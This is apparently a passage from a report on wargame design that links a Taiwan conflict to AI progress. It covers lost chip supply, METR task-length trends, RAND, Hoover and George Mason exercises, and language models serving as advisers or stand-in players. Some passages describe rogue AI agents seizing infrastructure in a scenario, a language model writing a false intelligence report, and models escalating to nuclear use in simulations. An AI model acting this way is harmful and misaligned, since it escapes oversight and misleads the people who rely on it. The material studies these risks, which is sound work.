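AI companies can also get compute from other users. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs services such as advertising systems and smaller companies' models. If a government gave those five developers all of it, their combined compute would more than double without any new chips. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so doubling it would replace roughly six months of normal growth. Reallocation is a good decision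 to leave to the players, because it involves choosing which businesses lose their compute.

**Better algorithms** let companies do more with the same chips. Suppose that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year. The useful compute then grows as follows:

- Normal year: 2.57 × 3 ≈ 7.7 times
- Year without Taiwan: 1.16 × 3 ≈ 3.5 times

On a logarithmic scale, progress in the year without Taiwan is about 61 percent of normal, or a little over seven months' worth. If algorithms did not improve, it would be less than two months' worth.

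The factor of three is only an illustration, and published price trends are a poor substitute for it. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, but this also reflects cheaper hardware and competition between companies. Researchers also need compute to test new algorithms, so the shortage could slow algorithmic progress. If it cuts the yearly gain from a factor of three to 1.5, the year brings only about four months' worth of progress at the normal rate. The assumed rate of algorithmic progress may affect the result more than anything the armed forces do, and it has less evidence behind it than any other assumption.

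The rule assumes that companies can still pay for chips. Spending on AI data centers and chips was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI notes that it takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. A war that caused a financial crisis could leave these companies unable to buy what the remaining plants produce. The original post in *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* imagines a Chinese victory combined with economic warfare that bursts an American AI bubble. A designer can represent such a crisis by further reducing the supply of new chips, even if no other plant closes.

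Intelligence Rising's facilitators have the impression that chip disruptions slow AI without stopping it. Under these assumptions, that seems right for a war that spares data centers and their power supply, because existing chips keep working and researchers keep finding better ways to use them. It could be wrong if attacks on data centers reduce the number of working chips, or if a long shortage also ends most progress in algorithms. Even then, AI development would probably pause for a long time rather than end permanently, since companies could keep using the AI systems they already have.

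### Who gains from the loss

A war that slows AI development everywhere could still change which country leads. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of global AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. If those shares apply to the stock of 53 million H100-equivalents, the United States has about 38 million and China about 5 million.

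After Taiwan's plants close, 8.3 million arrive from elsewhere. Suppose China makes half of these and the United States gets the other half. This split is generous to China and ignores every other country, but it keeps the example simple. "Captured output" is the share of Taiwan's normal production that China restores for its own use in the first year.

| Situation at the end of 2027 | United States, millions | China, millions | US lead |
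|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 98 | 14 | 7.2 to 1 |
| Taiwan's output lost to everyone | 42 | 9 | 4.5 to 1 |
| China captures 20% of it | 42 | 24 | 1.7 to 1 |
| China captures 44% of it | 42 | 42 | 1 to 1 |

China gains on the United States even if it captures none of Taiwan's chip production, because its own plants keep working while the United States loses its main supplier. But in this example, the United States still has more than four times as much compute as China at the end of the year. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* raises the concern that China could draw about level just by cutting off Taiwan's chips. To draw level within a year under the same assumptions, China would also have to capture a large part of Taiwan's production or destroy 86 percent of the American stock of compute.

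The worry is more reasonable over several years. As both countries added new chips, the American lead in installed chips would matter less, and the country that expanded production faster would win. China starts well behind. According to the Epoch AI summaries, a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, which is in Tennessee. The Chinese total excludes smuggled chips, but Epoch AI doubts that they amount to the millions China would need to catch up with the big American companies.

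Restoring 44 percent of Taiwan's output within a year of an invasion seems very unlikely. The plants would have to survive, and China would need their engineers, imported machines and a steady supply of parts from countries that had just imposed sanctions. The Taiwan team might also disable the plants first. If it doesn't, the facilitator could give China a separate roll for each remaining obstacle, since a single roll for "China captures TSMC" would probably make capture too easy. If China has a 70 percent chance of overcoming each of five obstacles, its chance of overcoming all five is 0.7⁵ ≈ 17 percent.

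A China team could also gain access to chips without invading, for example by lifting a blockade in return for looser American export controls or a share of TSMC's production. An American team that cares mainly about ending the crisis might accept this, and the deal could help Chinese AI more than capturing a damaged plant would. A designer should therefore write down in advance how many chips each concession would give China.

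### Two games with different clocks

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report results from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The length of the tasks that AI can complete, mostly in software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need and counts a task as within reach if the AI succeeds half the time. If the trend continues, task length grows by a factor of 2 to the power of (months / 3.6):

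| Game | Simulated time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS invasion game, one turn | 3.5 days | 2% |
| CSIS invasion game, typical run | 3 to 4 weeks | 14 to 19% |
| CSIS blockade game, fixed run | 20 weeks | 2.4 times |
| AI Futures exercise, one turn | 1 to 3 months | 1.2 to 1.8 times |
| Intelligence Rising, one turn | 2 years | About 100 times |

The best public models can now complete some tasks that would take a person up to 27 hours. During a four-week war, that limit would rise only to about 32 hours, a change too small to matter much to commanders. In one turn of Intelligence Rising, it would rise to about 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. AI can therefore stay fixed in the invasion game, but in Intelligence Rising the whole war has to be a single event.

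The contrast holds even if METR's trend is somewhat wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although the task lengths themselves were less certain. A 10 percent change in the doubling time would give growth of 67 to 170 times over two years and about a fifth over four weeks. The two-year projection is more uncertain than that range suggests, because nobody knows whether the trend will continue.

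The trend also reflects a period of rapidly growing compute, so a war should slow the trend. In the earlier example, a year without Taiwan brought 61 percent of the normal progress. If growth in task length slows by the same proportion, the doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 3.6 / 0.61 ≈ 5.9 months. Over that year, the task length of the AI systems available to players grows about fourfold instead of tenfold. The slowdown should begin some time after the war does, because companies will still be installing chips that left Taiwan before it.

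There are several ways to link the timeline of the war to that of AI development. The easiest is to play the games one after the other. A group plays a CSIS-style invasion, and the organizers convert the result into lost compute and use it to set up an AI race a month later. Both games keep their own rules, and each can have players who know the subject. But players in the AI race can't start the war, end it or change its goals, so this arrangement works for studying how the war affects the supply of compute but is almost useless for studying how AI development affects the motives for war.

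Running the war game and the AI game at the same time in separate rooms easily creates contradictions if each room keeps its own clock. The players acting as generals may be on the third day of the war while those running the AI companies are already in the following spring, making decisions that depend on how the war ended. To prevent this, the rooms would have to stop and wait for each other so often that separate clocks would have little advantage over a shared one.

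A shared clock with monthly turns is the simplest way to let each crisis affect the other. Two years of game time take 24 turns, or 12 hours of play if each turn lasts half an hour. But a month is a long time in an invasion. China could land troops, lose its fleet and start negotiating before the American team can act again.

Switching to shorter turns during a crisis, as suggested for Intelligence Rising, would probably work best. Two years of play might look like this:

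- Before the crisis: 2 turns of three months
- First month of the crisis: 4 turns of one week
- Siege and negotiations: 5 turns of one month
- Aftermath: 4 turns of three months

This makes 15 half-hour turns, or seven and a half hours of play. Designers would still need a table of prepared results for the war, since a full CSIS turn takes far longer than half an hour.

Shortening turns changes how many actions teams get per month. If teams kept Intelligence Rising's two policy actions in each weekly turn, a government at war would get eight a month, compared with fewer than one in peacetime. The crisis would then give officials more time for AI governance, which is the opposite of what the attention channel predicts. The designer should instead set a monthly number of actions and let teams decide how many to use on the war. Research progress should also be scaled to the length of the turn,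 so a weekly turn should increase task length by about 4 percent and should not include a full roll for a breakthrough.

### Whether AI forecasts should allow for a war

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level usually assume that the supply of chips keeps growing. In *AI 2027*, China considers attacking Taiwan only because the United States is ahead in compute. Critics in online discussions think this overlooks the possibility that China could attack for reasons unrelated to AI, before either government takes AGI seriously.

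The case for including a Taiwan war in AI forecasts is fairly strong if advanced AI is many years away. China is building up the forces it would need, and its leaders wanted control of Taiwan long before AGI became a concern. In late 2025, traders on the prediction market Manifold estimated about a 22 percent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. These estimates don't seem to cover blockades, and prediction markets are not very reliable at forecasting wars. But even half that risk would be hard to ignore in a forecast that depends on chips from Taiwan. The critics also want forecasters who leave out a war to at least say so.

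A forecaster can reply that every model leaves out some shocks. A financial crisis or a pandemic could delay AI as well, and people who study algorithms have no special knowledge of Chinese military plans. It also isn't entirely clear whether a war would slow AI or speed it up. Less compute would slow it, but a war might persuade governments to spend far more on AI and to drop safety rules.

The critics made their argument when some of the people behind *AI 2027* expected superintelligence in the 2030s. Forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, have since moved their dates much closer. If the decisive advances come in 2027, there is less time for an unrelated war to happen first.

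Two AGI forecasts, one with a war and one without, plus a separate estimate of the chance of war, would tell readers more than a single date that folds in the risk. Suppose there is a 37 percent chance of a war that delays AGI by two years. The average delay is 0.37 × 24 ≈ 9 months, but AGI in this example comes either on time or two years late. Keeping the estimates separate would also let a military expert disagree about the war without having to redo the AI forecast.

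An exercise needs both forecasts too, because its players may or may not go to war. The organizers can also include a war unrelated to AI by rolling a 20-sided die once for each simulated year and starting a crisis on a 1 or 2. The chance of a crisis is then 10 percent each year and 34 percent over four years, close to the market's figure. The players have to prepare for a war that might not come, for example by paying for a chip reserve. Runs in which the die starts the crisis can help organizers study supply and attention, but not motive.

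## Simulating government decisions in an AI emergency

A chip shortage takes months to slow AI development, but officials might have only days to decide how to respond to a blockade or a runaway AI system. RAND's Day After AGI exercises simulate the meeting where officials would make that decision. China features in at least three of the nine scenarios. RAND didn't design the exercises to study Taiwan, but in one of those scenarios the players brought up the Taiwan Strait themselves.

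### How a session works

Ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security. They represent the interests of their posts but don't have to imitate any real official. An expert briefs them on the crisis and answers questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of goals and options, and the group recommends a course of action. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the group repeats these steps. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first recommendation.

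The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and the rest of the world stays as it is today unless the scenario changes it. The current tension over Taiwan is therefore part of the game, even if no inject mentions it.

Smith and colleagues wanted a light format that many kinds of people could play because nobody knows what AGI will look like and experts disagree on how to define it. For the same reason, they expect the US government to make much of its AGI policy in response to particular crises. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now counts hundreds of such simulations, compared with the 52 that Girven reported earlier.

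RAND had used the "Day After" method before, mostly in studies of nuclear proliferation. For RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, senior officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through an attack on information systems during a major regional conflict. RAND has therefore already used the method to simulate two crises at once, although with older technology.

The short format limits how much detail players can discuss. Two hours give 13 players about nine minutes each to speak, and briefings take up some of that. A group can decide to escort gas tankers to Taiwan, but it doesn't have time to work out how.

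A note-taker records each discussion. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs and look for the judgments the discussion depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans they wanted written in advance. The analysts usually report whether a point came up in every run or only in one or two. But a point may come up in every run because of how the scenario was written. For example, if the briefing doesn't identify the attacker, every group will ask who it was.

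### Racing China or seeking an understanding

In the Two Moonshots scenario, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company claims it has already reached AGI and asks the government for direct support. A designer who reuses the scenario should probably raise the Chinese budget, since the world now spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI data centers and chips.

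A report by Joel Predd, Smith and colleagues summarizes six runs. The players disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and this affected how seriously they considered actions that would help American AI development but make the relationship with China less stable. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to skip its normal procedures.

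Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering Chinese progress or speeding up American progress, while those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

It is hard to tell from this whether the beliefs caused the recommendations. Someone who already wants to compete with China may find the first-mover argument convincing for that reason. A designer could test this by telling half the groups that the first country to reach AGI would stay ahead for decades, and the other half that a rival would catch up within months.

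The result would matter for the motive channel even though these players are American. A US government that believes in a lasting first-mover advantage may block more chip exports, which would give Beijing more to fear. Two Moonshots has no China team, so it covers only the American decisions and not Beijing's reaction.

The published summary of the six runs doesn't mention Taiwan or chips. When the players discussed what was holding AI companies back, they often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, and some wanted to give the companies access to government data. A blockade of Taiwan would probably have made chips their main concern. The summary mentions crisis stability as something the players might endanger, but they didn't have to manage a military crisis.

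Cyber Surprise, another scenario in Girven's account of the series, gives China a sudden lead in AI for cyber operations. This is useful because most discussions of preventive attack assume that China is falling behind. A designer could add a blockade and see whether the US team becomes more cautious about intervening or more eager to act before China's advantage grows.

### How the response depends on who gets the blame

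Robot Insurgency has the most direct link to Taiwan. In the first turn, hackers or AI systems have taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attacks and have begun taking over factories.

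In all four runs, the players' preferred response in the first turn depended on who they thought was behind the attack:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
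| Rogue AI agent | Quickly lock down networks around the world | Necessary partner |

The players considered these responses incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to cooperate closely against a rogue AI.

An AI accident could cause a confrontation over Taiwan just because officials mistake it for a Chinese attack. None of the three channels quite covers this danger. The evidence is limited, since the players were discussing what they would do if China were responsible, and Smith and colleagues don't report that any group decided it was. The scenario also didn't include a military crisis over Taiwan, and the report never mentions chips.

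The players were also less senior than the format suggests. Of the 50 people in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials. No group included anyone from an AI company, although many players thought the government would need these companies' help because most AI experts work in the private sector.

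Some of the players' requests would be hard to combine during a Taiwan crisis. They wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the emergency, and a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance, for dealing with a rogue AI. But deterrence often means moving ships or raising alert levels, which could make Chinese officials less willing to talk.

The players also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. These measures can be risky even if they are technically useful in every case, because during a blockade China might see them as preparations for an attack. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American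 team thought it was signaling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

The second turn is the same for everyone, so players who recommend mobilizing against China can regret it in the final discussion, but they don't have to ask an angry Chinese government for help. Having even two people play China in another room would make the exercise much more informative about Taiwan.

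Smith and colleagues suggest running the scenario again with players who can quickly identify the attacker. This would be a good comparison for a combined exercise. If groups that can reliably identify the attacker are much less likely to mobilize around Taiwan, better technical analysis of AI systems could help prevent a war.

### Games about preventive attack

Breakwater, a two-player game that RAND presented in April 2026, is about the risk that the AI rivalry leads one side to attack before the other gets too far ahead. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the report on the game that RAND's Abby Doll helped write, offers only "initial observations", according to its subtitle. At this stage, the game is better suited to suggesting hypotheses than to estimating how likely an attack is.

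A related RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, describes the factors that could push a government toward a preventive attack. According to the newsletter Import AI, the paper finds the risk highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage.

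Testing every combination of those four beliefs would require 16 versions of the briefing, or 48 runs if each version were run three times. That would take 96 players in a two-player game and 624 in a Day After exercise with 13 people per session. The disadvantage of the two-player game is that one person speaks for a whole government, so nobody in the room can object that the intelligence is weak or that the war would be a disaster.

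A simple calculation shows why the beliefs matter. Leaders who only compare costs would attack if:

chance that the attack works × chance of otherwise losing the race × cost of losing > cost of the war

Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale, a war costs China 60 and falling permanently behind costs it 100. China's leaders think they have a 90 percent chance of losing the race:

- An attack with an 80 percent chance of working: 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72, so they attack.
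- The same attack if the American lead would be temporary and cost only 40: 0.8 × 0.9 × 40 ≈ 29, so they wait.
- An attack with a 50 percent chance of working against a permanent lead: 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45, so they wait.

Real leaders don't have these numbers, and they may want Taiwan for other reasons. But the calculation suggests that organizers should ask the China team how long it expects an American lead to last and whether it thinks an attack would end that lead, as well as whether China is behind.

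Root (2026) takes the mathematical approach much further in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root works out the most likely actions in several versions of the race, then adds risks that both countries share, such as misuse and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Those risks could create conditions for cooperation. A mathematical model can show what consistent players would do, but its builder has to decide how much the players value each outcome. When people play a wargame, their choices can show what they seem to value, although they may choose differently in a real war.

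Anyone adapting Breakwater for a combined exercise should first check which targets a player can attack. A game that allows attacks only on a rival's AI program provides no direct evidence about Taiwan, even if the players attack often. In Intelligence Rising, for example, the trailing side sometimes attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. A combined version would need to offer sabotage, strikes on data centers, a blockade, an invasion and waiting as separate choices.

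The chance of success in the formula would differ for each target. If a China team chose Taiwan when an American company was so close to finishing that a chip shortage couldn't stop it, the organizers would have good reason to suspect that AI wasn't the team's main motive.

### A written scenario about fear of an American lead

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight scenarios for the geopolitical effects of AGI. The last, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", clearly illustrates how AI competition could give China a motive to act against Taiwan. China's leaders see the United States pulling ahead in AI while American export controls deny China advanced chips. They fear that they will fall behind permanently and lose power, so they decide on radical action, perhaps including a military threat to take Taiwan.

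The scenario ends with a growing danger that the conflict escalates out of control, which is roughly where a wargame would begin. Despite its title, it doesn't describe a nuclear war. It also doesn't explain how the conflict stops AI development, although it serves as the example of a future in which that happens.

The authors compare China's position with Japan's before Pearl Harbor, when American sanctions helped persuade Japanese leaders to start a war before Japan grew weaker. They also cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program as cases of states taking military risks to keep technology from a rival. Those two cases are less fitting precedents because the attackers were much stronger than their targets, whereas in the scenario the side that is behind in AI threatens the side that is ahead.

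All three cases also involved an attack. A fair comparison would include governments that considered a preventive attack and decided against it, as the United States did with China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Pavel and colleagues do name differences that could keep China from attacking, including its nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy.

The researchers chose the scenarios for their potential impact, not their likelihood. They tested and revised them in 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts, and warn that the scenarios may reflect what those experts pay attention to. Neither "Mushroom Cloud Computing" nor the interviews are therefore evidence that a war is likely.

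The assumptions behind the scenario's reasoning are visible. One is that perceptions of AGI could matter more than its actual capabilities. Another is that controlling a few key points in the AI supply chain is enough to hold back a rival. If China doubts this, an attack on Taiwan looks much less worthwhile, as in the calculation with a 50 percent chance of success.

A written scenario can also cover years of growing mistrust in a page, while a game needs hours to play through them. But the writer decides what both governments do, so no one playing the American government can offer to relax the chip controls at the last moment, and no one playing a Chinese official can argue that threatening Taiwan would make the sanctions worse.

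A wargame designer could use the first half of "Mushroom Cloud Computing" as the China team's briefing, leave out the move on Taiwan and the comparison with Pearl Harbor, and let the players decide what to do. Half of the China teams could read a version in which the American lead is expected to be temporary. If both groups threaten Taiwan equally often, fear of permanent decline probably isn't driving the threats.

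### A worked inject: a cyberattack during a blockade

The following illustrative inject combines the attribution problem from Robot Insurgency with a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Nobody has run it, and its numbers are invented except those with a cited source.

Each group has 12 people playing the US government and two playing China in another room. Every group faces the same AI emergency. Half the groups are also on day 9 of a blockade of Taiwan. The CSIS blockade game suggests Taiwan would run out of natural gas the next day, so these groups also have to decide whether the navy should escort gas tankers.

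All groups begin four days before a meeting with Chinese officials about AI accidents. A safety rule forbids anyone to use a new AI system on a critical network until independent testers have approved it. The designer has decided that AI agents outside any government's control caused the attack, but no player knows this.

1. **Minutes 0 to 15:** The facilitator briefs both teams separately.
2. **Minutes 15 to 60:** Cranes and driverless trucks stop working at three ports on the US West Coast, and a power failure kills 11 people. Intelligence agencies can't identify the attacker. An AI company offers a defensive system that hasn't passed its safety tests.
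3. **Minutes 60 to 70:** The China players learn which American actions they could have observed, but not the reasons for them. They write down what they think the United States is doing and choose a response.
4. **Minutes 70 to 110:** It is the next day. The US players learn how China has responded and that similar failures have hit two Chinese ports.
5. **Minutes 110 to 120:** The US players write down what each of their actions was supposed to tell Beijing.

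The ports are a realistic target. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a game in which China tries to delay American deployment during a move against Taiwan, the attacker also concentrated on West Coast ports. The observer should therefore treat suspicion of China as sensible.

The observer should instead watch how the players respond to the news about the Chinese ports. Suppose failures at those ports are three times as likely if someone other than China is responsible. If the players gave a 20 percent chance that China did it, the news should reduce this to about 8 percent. During a blockade they might reasonably start at 60 percent, and the news should reduce that to about 33 percent. Groups in a blockade can therefore remain much more suspicious without reasoning any worse, but a group that stays at 60 percent has ignored the evidence.

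| Subject | What the observer records | Possible effect of the blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' time | Minutes spent on the AI emergency, decisions made and decisions postponed | Players neglect tasks that groups without a blockade complete |
| Contacts with China | Each proposed message, its sender, whether it mentions the AI agents and how the China players understand it | Players cancel the AI meeting or discuss only the blockade with Beijing |
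| Safety rules | Whether players waive the testing rule, for which networks and for how long | Players grant a broad waiver with no end date |

The time officials spend on the AI emergency is easy to measure but can be misleading, because groups without a blockade can spend all 85 minutes of discussion on it and the others will almost certainly spend less. The observer should also prepare a list of tasks before the first run, such as isolating the affected data centers, calling the AI companies and saving a copy of the agents for analysis, and record which ones each group completes. If groups without a blockade complete five of six tasks on average and the others complete three, the observer can report which tasks the blockade displaced.

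The record of **contacts with China** should include messages that players propose and then drop. If one player suggests warning Beijing about the agents and another objects that this would look weak during a blockade, the objection is direct evidence of the attention channel. Comparing the two teams' written notes will also show whether they misunderstood each other as badly as the teams in Swaine's simulation did.

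The China players may offer to help against the agents if the US Navy stays away from the blockade. The organizers shouldn't suggest this deal, but they should be ready for it. The observer would record whether the US players accept it, reject it or try to keep the two issues separate.

Players may be tempted to waive the **safety rules** even without a blockade. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, at least some players expected the country to need AI defenses against AI-enabled cyberattacks and wanted plans for developing them quickly. A waiver could also be the right decision. Letting the untested system protect the three ports for 48 hours is very different from letting it run on every military network until further notice, so the observer needs to record where each waiver applies and how long it lasts. If both sets of groups grant the same kinds of waiver equally often, the cause is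 probably the AI emergency rather than the blockade.

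## Putting AI systems into a Taiwan crisis game

In the port scenario, an AI company offers the US government a defensive system that hasn't passed its safety tests. The Hoover Institution has put a similar choice to more than 200 people in a game about a crisis near Taiwan. AI is a tool in that game, and the players decide how far to trust it. In other exercises, a language model advises the players, takes their place or plays China.

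### A weapon that can fire without permission

The Hoover game ran from August 2023 to November 2024, with players from government, the military, industry and academia (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game*, 2024). The players act as deputy cabinet officials who advise the US president. The Hoover Institution's player briefing, *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation*, sets the crisis in 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan new missiles, China has rehearsed an invasion, and an American aircraft carrier has arrived near the Taiwan Strait. Chinese militia boats crowd the American ships and fire on a helicopter flying to a damaged destroyer, but nobody is hurt.

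The American commander then asks to switch on a new AI system that links the defenses of the group's ships, tells friend from foe and ranks targets by importance. It can wait for a person to approve each shot or fire by itself. In automatic mode, it makes the ships 25 to 30 percent more effective in combat. The president wants to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order.

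Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, report the results for 214 participants in 48 teams. Each team plays two moves:

1. The team learns how accurate the system was in tests (either 70 to 85 percent or 95 to 99 percent) and how well the crew has trained on it. It then chooses from seven orders, which range from firing at nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire at all costs. Three of them set who picks the targets and who fires.
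2. The president uses the system whatever the team recommended, and it kills Chinese militia members by mistake. Some teams learn that China is using the incident to claim control of the sea and air around Taiwan, and others that China has protested but withdrawn its boats. The team chooses its response from a list that includes military action, diplomacy, sanctions and cyber operations.

China's behavior affected what the human teams did, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect. It would be surprising if officials didn't care whether a weapon is right 75 or 97 percent of the time, and 48 teams are too few to show that they don't. If 24 teams saw each level of accuracy and half of one group chose automatic fire, the share in the other group would have to differ by about 27 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.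 A huge effect is therefore unlikely, but the game could easily have missed a moderate one.

As in RAND's cyberattack scenario, the second move doesn't depend on the first, and nobody plays the other side. The game is therefore good evidence of how people respond to an AI accident, but not of whether their own rules would have prevented it.

In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a later version in autumn 2025, this time from China's side. Congressional staff and China specialists in Washington played top Chinese military officials. Their AI system had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. Keating's group recommended using it only if a person gave the final order to fire. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed American troops, and the United States moved toward a formal alliance with Taiwan.

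Every group in that session kept a person in control, however bad the crisis became. This probably reveals more about Washington professionals than about the Chinese officials they were playing. Because the malfunction was scripted, the session also didn't test whether the person giving the final order would have noticed the mistake, which is the most interesting part. A designer could test this by showing players a fishing boat that the system has labeled as an attacker and giving them two minutes to approve or refuse the shot.

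A real incident suggests that human approval can be weak protection when AI also supplies the information. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The intelligence report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. People were supervising the AI and would have carried out the interception themselves. Organizers of a combined exercise could include a similar false report, tell only half the groups that AI wrote it, and see who asks for a second source.

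Weapons set to fire automatically can also serve as a threat. Keating describes a thought experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, in which President Kennedy programs a system to fire on any Soviet ship that runs the blockade of Cuba. The Soviet Union might find this more believable than a promise to fight, but nobody could stop the system if it misread what a ship was doing. Testing the idea requires a live China team that can learn how the Americans have set their weapons and decide whether to defy the threat.

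### AI as an adviser or a stand-in

*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, held in April 2025. The game involved fictional countries rather than Taiwan. Six people each chose an assistant based on GPT-4o, with a personality such as "Pacifist", "Aggressor" or "Strategist". Three quarters of those who answered a survey said the assistant had suggested an action they hadn't considered. Since three quarters of six isn't a whole number, this was probably three people out of four.

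All the respondents also agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", which measures their trust in it rather than its accuracy. The false report about the Chinese ship presumably seemed accurate too.

In December 2023, the National Security Institute at George Mason University tested AI as a replacement for the whole group of advisers. (A note in its write-up dates the game to December 2024, but the write-up came out in May 2024.) The organizers adapted the Hoover scenario and ran it for two councils at once. Nine people with government experience sat on one, and GPT-4 played all nine roles on the other. Staff members playing China responded to each council separately over three turns of about 40 minutes each.

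| Turn | China's pressure | Human council | GPT-4 council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surrounds a disabled US destroyer | Authorizes force to reach the ship | Allows force only if Americans are directly threatened, and seeks talks |
| 2 | Blocks trade routes and is behind cyberattacks on Taiwan | Threatens to escort merchant ships and orders a cyber operation against Chinese jamming | Strengthens cyber defenses and sanctions some Chinese commanders |
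| 3 | Stops electronics exports to the US and moves troops near Taiwan's outlying islands | Imposes huge sanctions, prepares escorts and promises to defend the main island | Raises military readiness and condemns China |
| Ending | | China backs down | China seizes the islands of Kinmen and Matsu and keeps up its blockade |

The human council had privately decided not to defend Kinmen and Matsu, while GPT-4 recommended preparing to respond quickly if China escalated there. But China attacked the islands only in the game against GPT-4. The debriefing showed that the China players had judged the humans more willing to fight overall, and that GPT-4's tougher position came too late to change their minds.

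One run is too little evidence to conclude that a cautious AI adviser invites aggression. The China players were also Americans who had been present for some of the human council's conversations. Hearing former officials talk about using force may be more convincing than reading a list of recommendations from GPT-4. A fairer test would give the China team only written decisions from both councils, in the same format, without identifying which came from the AI.

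The results were more encouraging for AI as an adviser. GPT-4 suggested evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign to counter Chinese propaganda, none of which the human council had considered. The humans said afterwards that they would probably have considered such suggestions and often adopted them. But GPT-4 skipped some questions. At the start, it ranked the goals of only four of the nine officials, and the staff didn't ask again because they wanted to keep the game realistic.

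Lamparth and colleagues compared their 48 human teams with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each simulated game, a single model wrote the discussion of a six-person team and then chose the team's actions. They simulated 80 games for each setup. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

However, GPT-3.5 wasn't necessarily the best stand-in. In a direct comparison, it chose to fire at Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than either of the newer models. Counting how many decisions matched gives that choice the same weight as whether to gather intelligence at home. "About as often" also means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, which is more likely with few human teams.

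GPT-3.5 ordered fire on Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often when the briefing included the president's three priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. Perhaps the first priority, protecting American lives, had more influence. A person might make the same choice, but a game designer would want to know that one paragraph of the briefing can change the model's decisions this much.

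The simulated officials also hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their decisions. In the CIA game, the assistants' personalities clearly changed their advice, even though it used GPT-4o, which was also one of the models in the Hoover comparison. This may be because each assistant in the CIA game played one character, while the model in the Hoover comparison had to invent six people and their conversation. Anyone who wants AI players to argue with each other should probably run a separate copy of the model for each role.

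### Why findings on escalation differ

At George Mason, GPT-4 was more cautious than people, but Lamparth and colleagues warn that language models can be more aggressive. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models in their study as significantly more aggressive than human players, but the result depended on the setup. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made more aggressive choices, closer to those of the human teams, when they wrote out a discussion first. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the human teams as the discussion got longer.

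The scoring is also crude. In the second move, it counts diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalation and everything else, including gathering foreign intelligence, as aggressive. A team that opens talks and tries to find out what China is planning scores zero. The score also doesn't measure what happens next. At George Mason, GPT-4 behaved peacefully by most such measures, but its game ended with Chinese troops on two Taiwanese islands.

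In Payne's own study, three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, choosing each turn from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), at least one model used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

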